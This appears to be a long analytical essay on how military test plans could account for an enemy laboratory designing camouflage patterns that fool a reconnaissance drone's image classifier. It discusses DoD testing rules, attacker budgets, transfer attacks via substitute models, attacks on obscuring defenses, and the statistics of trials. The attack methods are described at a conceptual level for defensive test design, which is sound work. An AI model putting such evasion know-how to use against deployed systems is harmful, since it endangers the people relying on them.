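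A more awkward difficulty is that a statement this general would fit almost any AI system and any rich state. If analysts validated it for every program, planners could no longer use it to decide which systems to worry about. The best way to distinguish systems is probably by the adversary's opportunity to obtain them. An army will lose hundreds of small drones over enemy territory, but a classifier that runs only on a server in a guarded building may never leave the building.

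### Evidence before the first drone flies

The third premise is most convincing for the pattern itself, because the institute can design it indoors and has no reason to show it to anyone. It is less convincing for the things the institute needs first.

No drones will have crashed behind enemy lines before the army fields them, so the institute would probably have to steal the classifier from the contractor or a supplier. Several offices are supposed to watch for this. Manual 5000.99 has test planners assess the risk that data about the system will leak, and monitor breaches in the defense industry. The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction on acquisition intelligence requires the program protection plan to include an analysis of how an enemy might obtain critical information through reverse engineering. The instruction also has the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review compromises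 of program information as required and recommend responses to the officials who sponsor the requirements.

The instruction doesn't list testers among the people who receive those recommendations. However, the assessment of who might steal the design feeds into the program protection plan, which Manual 5000.100 includes among the documents that affect the scope of testing. The assessment can therefore reach testers indirectly, if they read the plan and ask what a thief would do next.

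News of a theft is good evidence of opportunity, but it doesn't show that the thief can design a pattern. A lack of news is weaker evidence of safety, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the theft can go unnoticed.

The program's own vulnerability analysis can also supply evidence. Suppose two of the contractor's engineers, working for three weeks on an ordinary computer, find a pattern that hides a tank. Their result shows that the attack is possible and roughly how much time and equipment it takes someone with a copy of the classifier, though it isn't direct evidence about the institute. If the institute employs twenty people with similar skills, the analyst no longer has to guess whether it could do the same. The analyst can judge this from the institute's staff and equipment, without knowing whether it has a secret pattern.

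The objections to the three premises give the testers several ways to include the laboratory.

| Way into the test | What the rules provide | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Live fire test of evasion | Required for the AI systems the manual covers | To use a designed pattern and not just a net |
| Cooperative test of the drone's protections | Required, and repeated for acquisition decisions | To give the testers the model and time to attack it |
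| Discovered weakness used in an operational test | Required once somebody has found the weakness | To look for it |
| Validated institute, with no known technique | Permitted | To ask for the judgment, then accredit a team |
| News of a theft | Monitoring required | To tell the testers, who must then act on it |

The rules don't limit testing to observed tactics, but a program could decline every choice in the last column, and test little beyond observed tactics, without clearly breaking a rule.

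### Money and time

Whether a program makes those choices depends partly on their cost. Manual 5000.100 requires the test strategy to list the threat systems it needs, the resources for accrediting any surrogates, and the cost by fiscal year. A team that will spend three months attacking a classifier is harder to budget for than an inflatable tank, because nobody knows beforehand whether three months will be enough.

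The same manual makes it slightly harder to leave the team out without notice. For each limitation in the testing, planners must propose a way to reduce it and identify the extra resources this would take. So if the drone's plan includes no attacks on the classifier with designed patterns, it should also include the cost of adding them. Reviewers can then debate that cost, which is easier than debating whether the institute exists.

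The manual's method for deciding how much independent testing a program needs is less helpful. It lists nine example factors, including the system's complexity, the quality of its requirements and how closely the test environment resembles real operations. One factor is the system's sensitivity to failure or compromise, but none is the enemy's skill. A separate risk assessment covers enemies, but a drone that looks simple could still easily be assigned little independent testing under this method.

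Time is a separate problem that more money doesn't always solve. In the main operational test, the drone must have the software intended for production. The laboratory's method works best against the final classifier, which may arrive only weeks before the test. The test plan is due at the operational test office at least 30 days before the test, so if the testers start attacking the classifier when it arrives, they may have to submit the plan before they know whether they have an attack.

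Faster ways of buying equipment make this worse. Rapid fielding aims to start production within six months, so a three-month search would take up half of that time. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 test instruction, follow-on operational tests, the usual occasion for trying new threats, also don't apply to urgent purchases or rapid fielding. The army could still attack the classifier later, because the same instruction has live fire testing continue after a system enters service, but by then soldiers would already rely on the drones.

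### Requirements that come from the threat report

A weakness can also go unnoticed because it violates no requirement. Under the 2020 instruction, a program compares the threat with the capabilities it needs, then writes engineering specifications that exceed what the threat can do. This makes sense when the threat is a jammer of known power. For the drone, it might produce a requirement to find 90 percent of tanks under nets and among decoys. The contractor could meet that requirement with a drone that finds none of the tanks whose paint is designed to evade detection.

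An operational test of the whole unit is supposed to catch this. Manual 5000.99 also has the testers look for weak or missing requirements, and the program manager must use their findings when writing the contract. The testers could therefore ask early for a requirement about designed patterns. If they wait until the contract is signed, the contractor can reasonably ask for more money to meet it.

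The army needs to know how much an attack would hurt a unit, even if the drone was never built to resist it. Another argument a manager might make, that testing the drone against such an attack is pointless, is therefore a poor one. DOT&E's guidance on satellites rejected that argument, but the department canceled the guidebook containing it in December 2024.

### The person who pays for the test

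Under the 2024 instruction, the program manager funds testing that might reflect badly on the program and sets up the working group that plans it. The manager and that group agree on how much to test, and the test strategy records their agreement. The instruction's glossary makes the manager accountable for "credible cost, schedule, and performance reporting".

Suppose that attacking the drone's classifier would cost $600,000 and take three months. If the team finds nothing, the manager has used up the money and the time. If it finds a pattern that fools the classifier, the manager must also pay for retraining and more tests, and explain the delay. If nobody looks, the plan lists a limitation and the program continues. The harm falls on the soldiers who later miss the tanks, and by then the manager may well have another job. Even an honest manager could decide that the money would be better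 spent on batteries.

However, a manager who would dread an attack on the classifier a month before the production decision might welcome one two years earlier, because a weakness found early is often cheap to fix. The 2024 instruction gives this as a reason for bringing realistic conditions into testing early. The result would apply only to the early classifier, so it couldn't replace a later attack, but it would show the contractor what kinds of problems to expect.

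The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that program offices talk early with testers and operators about how to measure performance, and suggests sharing models of the adversary. Sharing these models would let the drone's contractor prepare for an institute that has a stolen copy of the classifier. The testers should still withhold the actual patterns they intend to paint, as they withhold the independent test set.

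The operational test office is the main check on the manager. It can refuse to approve a plan and can make recommendations about test budgets. A manager whose program isn't on the office's list has more freedom to settle for nets.

### The case for testing what enemies already do

There is a good case that testers *should* concentrate on observed tactics, even if they had the money and time for more.

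Real crews, short of sleep and supplies, have found observed tactics worth using, and no imagined attack has passed that test. Nets and barns are cheap and work against drones of many designs. A drone that fails against nets will fail on its first day in combat. Testers are scarce, and testing against specially designed paint takes time away from testing against nets, smoke or jamming.

Basing tests on observed tactics also helps limit their scope. If an intelligence analyst requires evidence for each threat, the program does not have to address every enemy an engineer can imagine.

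The most serious danger is that a test against an all-knowing enemy will reject useful equipment. Suppose the army can choose between two drones. The first finds 75 percent of ordinary tanks, including those under nets, but only 10 percent of tanks with a pattern designed against it. The second finds 60 percent of tanks of either kind. If *p* is the share of tanks with designed paint, the first drone is better as long as

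$$0.75(1-p)+0.10\,p \;>\; 0.60$$

which is true whenever *p* is below about 23 percent. Nearly a quarter of the enemy's tanks would have to carry the pattern before the second drone became the better choice. An army that bought the second drone because it did best against the laboratory would find fewer tanks in almost any war that anyone has seen so far. The comparison with having no drone is starker still. If scouts on foot find 20 percent of the tanks, even the first drone is a great improvement until about 85 percent of them are painted.

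This argument is a good reason to try the nets first, and not to fail a drone simply because an expert with a stolen copy can fool it. It doesn't justify leaving the pattern out of the tests. The army can make the comparison only because someone measured the 10 percent, and the enemy chooses *p*. Once the institute has a pattern that works, painting the hundredth tank costs little more than painting the first, so *p* could go from zero to nearly one in a single season. The first drone would then find about one tank in ten. The army might still prefer to buy it, but would want a new classifier ready.

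### Countering guided drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives some support to testing against observed tactics. Both sides fly enormous numbers of small attack drones, most of them steered by a person through a video link, so jamming the link is an obvious defense. Developers responded with *terminal guidance*, in which the pilot picks a target and software keeps the drone on it for the last part of the flight, even if the link fails. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

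Jamming a drone's control link does much less when the drone no longer needs that link. By 2025, troops on both sides were hanging nets over roads near the front, fitting cages to vehicles and shooting at drones with shotguns. None of these defenses requires knowledge of the drone's software. A net stops a drone the same way whether a pilot or a program is steering it, which is a large advantage for soldiers who can't tell which kind is coming.

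A closer parallel to the laboratory comes from Russian air bases, where ground crews began laying car tires across the wings of parked bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tires could make it hard for an image-matching weapon to recognize an aircraft. If that was the purpose, the tires were a reactive threat to image recognition. The tactic required no stolen model and very little money, and a tester could reproduce it in an afternoon.

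It is less clear how well the tires worked. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked several air bases with drones smuggled into Russia on trucks. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones switched to AI when they lost their signal, and its video showed drones reaching bombers that had tires on their wings. But tires wouldn't confuse a human pilot, and pilots were steering the drones at least part of the time.

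This evidence is a poor guide to how an enemy would treat the US army's drone. In Ukraine, many workshops build many kinds of drone and change them often, so a pattern designed against one program might be useless within weeks. The institute's work would be much more worthwhile against an army that buys several thousand drones with the same classifier. Also, with terminal guidance, a person has usually chosen the target already, so the software only has to follow it rather than find a tank in an empty-looking field.

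A pattern that fools a classifier would also be hard to notice, because the soldier would see the same map as if no tank were there. A net that stops a drone leaves visible wreckage. Battlefield reports therefore record crude countermeasures much more reliably than subtle ones.

An enemy may also be holding back a good pattern, because once it appears on a tank, the other side can photograph it and retrain its models. Armed forces already avoid using some radar and radio settings, known as war reserve modes, in peacetime so that nobody can study them. A state that expected to fight the United States one day would have a similar reason not to use its best pattern in a smaller war.

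A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain state can design such patterns. If it can, there is perhaps one chance in five that it would use them in the present war or lend them to an ally, and one chance in two that anyone would notice. The chance of hearing nothing from a state that has the ability is then 90 percent. After hearing nothing, the planner's estimate should become

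$$\frac{0.30\times0.90}{0.30\times0.90+0.70}\approx 0.28$$

The planner's figures are guesses. Someone certain that the state would use any patterns it had, and that others would notice, should conclude from the lack of reports that it has none. With less confident guesses, the estimated chance that it has them falls only from 30 percent to 28.

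## How a test plan could specify an optimizing attacker

The rules leave it to the drone's planners to decide how strong the laboratory should be. The planners could write an attacker budget and treat each limit in it as a test *factor*, a condition that testers vary on purpose and record, like the drone's height or the weather. The plan might then specify three people with a copy of the classifier and ten weeks to try to hide tanks from it, just as it specifies a flight at 100 meters in light rain.

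Test engineers can already run the attack with HEART, a free IBM Research tool that is part of a Pentagon program for AI testing software. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* follows a fictional engineer who tests a drone's object detector after learning that a sticker on a tank could make the model label the tank a civilian car. The first part uses only five pictures, so it teaches the commands but isn't a template for a real test. HEART's *Overview* is more useful for planning because it tells testers to settle what the attacker knows and wants before designing anything.

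### Five limits, and who could vouch for them

A budget for the drone might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Limit | What the plan allows | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Version 3 of the classifier, with its parameters | Counterintelligence staff, from thefts and lost drones |
| Queries | As many pictures as one captured drone can label in a month | The contractor's engineers, from the drone's speed and security |
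| Time | Three people for ten weeks | Intelligence analysts, from the institute's staff |
| Computing power | Eight graphics cards | Intelligence analysts, from the institute's purchases |
| Physical means | Four matte paints that a crew can apply in a day, and no lamps or lasers | The service's intelligence center, and army engineers with a tank |

The limit on the attacker's knowledge probably matters most, and it is hard to check because the theft of a model can go unnoticed. A RAND report on protecting the parameters of the most advanced commercial models warns that, if AI improves quickly, adequate security will take far more investment than companies seem likely to make. A drone contractor may well have weaker security than those companies.

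The number of queries depends on what the enemy has captured. If a captured drone still runs and labels ten pictures a second, the institute can get 864,000 answers a day. If it can only watch which of its tanks get shelled, it may get twenty answers in a season. Planners should decide which situation they are testing, because a round number in between might represent neither.

If the contractor retrains the classifier on a schedule, the interval between retrainings is a natural limit on the attacker's time. A pattern that takes fourteen weeks to design is too late for a classifier that is replaced after twelve, unless the pattern also works on the next version.

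Limits on computing power are the hardest to justify. Athalye and colleagues, who broke the classifier defenses in 2018, argue that it isn't meaningful to restrict an attacker's computing power artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand steps. Computing time is cheap compared with skilled staff, so stopping the search early saves little money and may make the classifier look safer than it is. The plan should allow enough computing power for the team to continue until its patterns stop improving.

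Testers can largely check whether an enemy could physically apply a design by giving a tank crew the design, the paint and a day to apply it. Software can also build such limits into its search for a pattern. One attack in HEART restricts a pattern's size and shape so that someone could apply it as stickers, and looks for patterns that still work when the light and viewpoint change. HEART's *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks* includes a laser beam attack, so testers can also simulate light that an enemy might emit.

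The plan should also specify whether the attackers can use their budget for anything besides patterns. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), an attacker who already has access to the computers often finds it more practical to attack an AI component through ordinary hacking than through a mathematical attack. Cyber access is also the most likely source of risk according to a National Academies report on testing the Air Force's AI. Someone who can reach the laptop that loads the classifier could raise the score a picture needs before the drone reports a tank. If the plan allows only painted patterns, its result applies only to those, and the cyber testers have to test the laptop.

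A generous attacker budget is as much an assumption about the enemy as a small one, so planners should give evidence for either, even when they set every limit as high as possible to be safe. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* notes that commentators long assumed Iran and North Korea could easily follow Russia and China in building countermeasures. It suggests revisiting that assumption now that US-built defenses have intercepted Russian missiles equipped with them.

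### Attackers sorted by level

*Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), from Sandia National Laboratories, which does security research for the US government, sorts cyber and physical attackers into a few levels by what they can do, regardless of who they are. Three of its attributes describe commitment: how far the attackers will go, how much they need to stay hidden, and how long they can work. The others describe resources: technical staff, knowledge and access. In Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008), attackers at the top level have hundreds of technical staff and years or decades to work, far more than the institute has.

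The scheme was created partly because power companies and other owners of critical infrastructure mostly can't see classified intelligence about the attackers they face. Intelligence analysts assign each known group to a level, and the companies plan for that level without seeing the evidence behind it. An analyst could do the same for the drone's contractor, who may not be cleared to read about the institute.

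Because each level combines all the attributes, some attackers may not fit any level well. Two engineers with a stolen classifier, for example, have excellent knowledge but hardly any staff. It would be better to keep the drone's limits separate but choose only a few combinations, because even three settings for each of the five limits would give 3^5 = 243 attackers.

Dwivedi (2024) argues in *A Multidimensional Cyber Threat Scenario Enumeration Model for Resilience Engineering* that past incidents and intelligence forecasts give only a limited view of future attacks. The paper instead builds scenarios from six dimensions, including how the attacker gets in, what the attack damages, and when in a system's life it happens. Engineers start with up to 1,215 combinations and drop those that don't apply to their system. The method deliberately leaves out how capable the attacker is, so planners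 could use it to choose the kinds of attack and use a budget to set their strength.

Sandia also separates the cost of discovering an attack from the costs of developing it and carrying it out. For the drone, these are roughly the costs of finding a weakness in the classifier, designing a pattern that exploits it, and painting the tanks. A rich state could pay for the first two and give the finished design to an ally that can afford only the painting. A planner who estimated the attacker's budget from the ally's laboratories alone would set it much too low.

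*Unique mission focuses on exposing systems' vulnerabilities* (Kleiman, 2006) describes Space CHOP, an Air Force red-team program that looked for weaknesses in military space systems three or four times a year. Each team normally had four junior officers and about four months. The officers had no inside knowledge and relied on the internet, libraries and whatever they could persuade people to tell them. The program's managers wanted outsiders because the teams were imitating terrorists and rogue states. The teams succeeded more often than not, and the managers described their work as a complement to ordinary vulnerability analysis. A similar team would add little to the cost of the drone's test, but it couldn't replace a laboratory that has the classifier.

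### When the testers can't have the model

The contractor may refuse to hand over the classifier, or the army may consider it too sensitive to give to a red team. In either case, the testers can attack a *substitute model*, a classifier built to resemble the real one, and then try the resulting patterns on the real classifier. Someone with clearance can run that last step, which is the only one that requires the real file.

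A substitute can be quite close to the original if the contractor trains it on the same pictures with the same architecture, but it won't be a copy. Training usually involves some randomness, and the Department of Defense manual on testing AI systems warns that repeated runs on the same data can produce different models. If the testers can't get the training pictures either, they have to collect their own, and the substitute will probably be less similar.

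The testers can estimate how much this matters by building several substitutes. Suppose the contractor trains five classifiers from the same pictures, and the team designs a pattern against the first. It hides tanks in 70 percent of pictures from the first classifier and in 35 to 50 percent from the other four. If the contractor trained the real classifier in the same way, it should behave much like a sixth member of the group, so the team might expect the pattern to succeed somewhere around 35 to 50 percent of the time. If the real figure turns out to be 5 percent, the real classifier must differ in some way that the testers should look into. (These numbers are invented too.)

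An attack pattern that works on the real classifier shows a real weakness regardless of how the team found it, but a failed attack shows much less, because an enemy with the actual model file could have done better. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) allow stand-ins for the data and the operating environment when testers measure ordinary performance. But they rate both the trained model and its training data "critical" for assessing attacks on the model, meaning that testers can't do that part satisfactorily without them.

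A test with a substitute therefore represents an attacker with partial knowledge, and the testers should report it that way, not as the result for an attacker with a full copy. Smith and colleagues also want the final report to list whatever the team lacked the resources to assess, and the risks this leaves.

A substitute model can be useful even when the testers have the real one. Some defenses leave the weakness in place but hide the information an attack uses to improve its patterns, so a direct attack fails. HEART recommends training a second model on the same data without the defense, attacking that model, and trying the resulting patterns on the defended one. If they work, the defense has only made the weakness harder to find.

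### How the verdict depends on *p*

Suppose the testers have run two attackers, with these invented results. The drone misses 15 percent of tanks that use observed tactics, such as nets and decoys, and 80 percent of tanks painted by a white-box attacker. The army will accept a drone that misses no more than 25 percent. If *p* is the share of encounters that involve the white-box attacker, the drone meets the limit on average only when

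$$0.15(1-p)+0.80\,p\le 0.25,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\frac{0.10}{0.65}\approx 0.15$$

The same drone passes if the white-box attacker is responsible for one encounter in ten and fails if the attacker is responsible for one in five.

The verdict depends mainly on *p*, which no test of the drone can measure, so measuring the 80 percent figure more accurately wouldn't settle it. The highest tolerable *p* would be about 22 percent if the true figure were 60 percent, and about 12 percent if the pattern hid every tank.

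Intelligence analysts may be unable to estimate *p* either. They would have to judge whether the institute has the classifier, whether it has found a pattern that works outdoors, how many tanks the enemy will paint, and whether those tanks will be where the drones fly. An honest analyst might say that *p* is between 5 and 40 percent. The average miss rate is then between 18 and 41 percent, which is too wide a range to help someone decide whether to buy the drone. If the program office is allowed to choose a single figure from that range, it can determine whether the drone passes the test.

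Even a correct estimate of *p* can mislead if the enemy saves its pattern for a decisive battle. Suppose the drones encounter 2,000 tanks in a year. Of these, 1,900 have ordinary nets and decoys, and the drones miss 285. The other 100 are painted with the pattern and all appear on the morning of the enemy's main attack, when the drones miss 80. Over the year, *p* is 5 percent and the drones miss 365 tanks, or about 18 percent, which is well within the limit. But they miss 80 percent of the tanks in the main attack, after soldiers have spent the year learning to trust them.

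An average treats a missed tank as equally harmful on any day. That may be reasonable for faults caused by fog, whose timing doesn't depend on how much damage a miss would do, but an enemy can choose the most damaging moment. The testers should therefore also report what happens to a unit when every tank it faces has the pattern. The army can still decide that such an attack is unlikely, but it will know how much damage one would do.

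### Thirty tanks found out of thirty

Now suppose the testers paint a pattern on tanks, run 30 independent trials, and the drone finds the tank every time. If the true miss rate were *q*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)^30, which falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 9.5 percent. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the drone misses fewer than about 9.5 percent of tanks with this pattern under these conditions.

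That is well within the 25 percent limit, but the trials have to be independent. Thirty frames from one flight don't count as 30 trials, because the light, angle and mud are nearly the same in all of them. Suppose the testers paint six tanks and fly over each five times. If all five flights over each tank give the same result, the testers have only six independent trials and can rule out only miss rates above about 39 percent.

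The testers can allow up to three misses in 30 trials and still show that the miss rate is under 25 percent. But a drone that truly misses 15 percent of tanks would do that well only about a third of the time, so a test this small would usually fail a drone that meets the requirement. With 100 trials they could allow 17 misses, and the same drone would pass about three times in four. The extra flights cost money, but a program manager might reasonably pay for them to reduce the chance of rejecting a good drone.

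All of this applies to only one pattern. Thirty successes, or even 3,000, give no evidence about a pattern that nobody tried, because the testers didn't draw theirs at random from those the institute might use, and the institute will look for one that works. A pass against an optimizing attacker means that a particular team with a particular budget looked for a damaging pattern and didn't find one.

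### Uneven teams and old results

If that is what a pass means, the result depends heavily on the team. One team might find a pattern in a week that another would miss in three months, and a contractor could fairly complain that its drone was tested by the better team.

Running several teams adds only limited assurance. If five independent teams of similar ability each use the same budget and all fail, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that such a team would succeed less than about 45 percent of the time. Few programs could afford even five. It is cheaper to check the team first. Testers can give it a classifier with known weaknesses and see whether it finds them, much as HEART suggests trying attacks on models for which others have already published results. They can also give every program the same automated attack as a minimum and have people try to improve on it. *Digital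 Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), a study sponsored by the operational test office, calls for standard measures of how well defenses work and recommends using generative AI to attack models during testing. AI systems have since become much better at searching for attacks, so an automated minimum could now be fairly demanding.

Cyber tests show that even a weak team can expose serious vulnerabilities. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) described how small red teams with little time repeatedly disrupted units' missions. They used tools readily available on the internet, according to Defense One's *DOD highly vulnerable to cyberattack from sophisticated opponents* (2013). But a team needs to be free to succeed. Smith and colleagues recommend keeping it independent of the developers and protecting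 its members' careers from retaliation.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The Space CHOP teams worked largely from open sources, and their final reports were still classified. The drone's results would be more sensitive, because if the institute read that a stolen classifier lets an enemy hide 80 percent of its tanks, it would know that the theft is worth attempting. The people who buy and use the drone can be cleared to read the results, but other contractors and outside researchers would learn little from the test. The army could perhaps publish the budgets and methods while keeping the miss rates secret.

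The results also go out of date. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI systems warns that rapid changes to a system make it harder to draw general conclusions from particular tests, so a report should name the version of the classifier that the team attacked. The time needed to defeat a classifier may remain useful for longer than the pattern that defeated it. If the team needed six weeks for version 3, five for version 4 and six for version 5, the army could reasonably plan on the same contractor's version 6 lasting about as long, until a test shows otherwise.

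### A result for each budget

The remaining objection is that every system will fail against a strong enough attacker, which is a good reason not to rely on a single pass mark. HEART agrees that an attack of unlimited strength should in theory be able to reduce any model's accuracy to zero. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* recommends measuring performance as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries. The testers could also measure performance as a function of the attacker's whole budget, and give the army a table like this one, in which all the numbers are again invented.

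| Attacker | What the attacker has | Work | Tanks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank crews | Nets and decoys from stores | One day | 15% |
| Team without the classifier | Published classifiers to practice on | Three people, ten weeks | 22% |
| Team with a captured drone | The drone's answers to any picture | Three people, ten weeks | 45% |
| Team with the file | A full copy of the current classifier | Three people, ten weeks | 80% |

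The drone meets the 25 percent limit against the first two attackers but not against the others. The figure rises most when an enemy gets hold of the classifier, which a single average would hide. The army might therefore ask the contractor to make a crashed drone erase its own memory, which could hold an enemy to 22 percent instead of 45 if it worked every time.

Testers can also use the table to check their own work. If a team with the file does worse than a team without it, the fault is probably in the first team's search. Repeating the test in the last row with less time would separate drones that look equally bad at ten weeks. A drone that holds out for eight weeks is much better than one that fails on the second day, especially if the contractor retrains the classifier every month.

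The table doesn't determine whether the army should buy the drone. For that decision, the army can set a limit for each row before the test, perhaps 25 percent for the first two and 50 percent for the captured drone. It can require the full-copy result to be reported without setting a limit for it. These limits would depend on a judgment about which attackers the drone will probably meet, so the uncertainty about *p* would remain. But the judgment would be in writing, and if a classifier disappears from the contractor's network a year later, the army can look up the full-copy result in the last row instead of rerunning the test.
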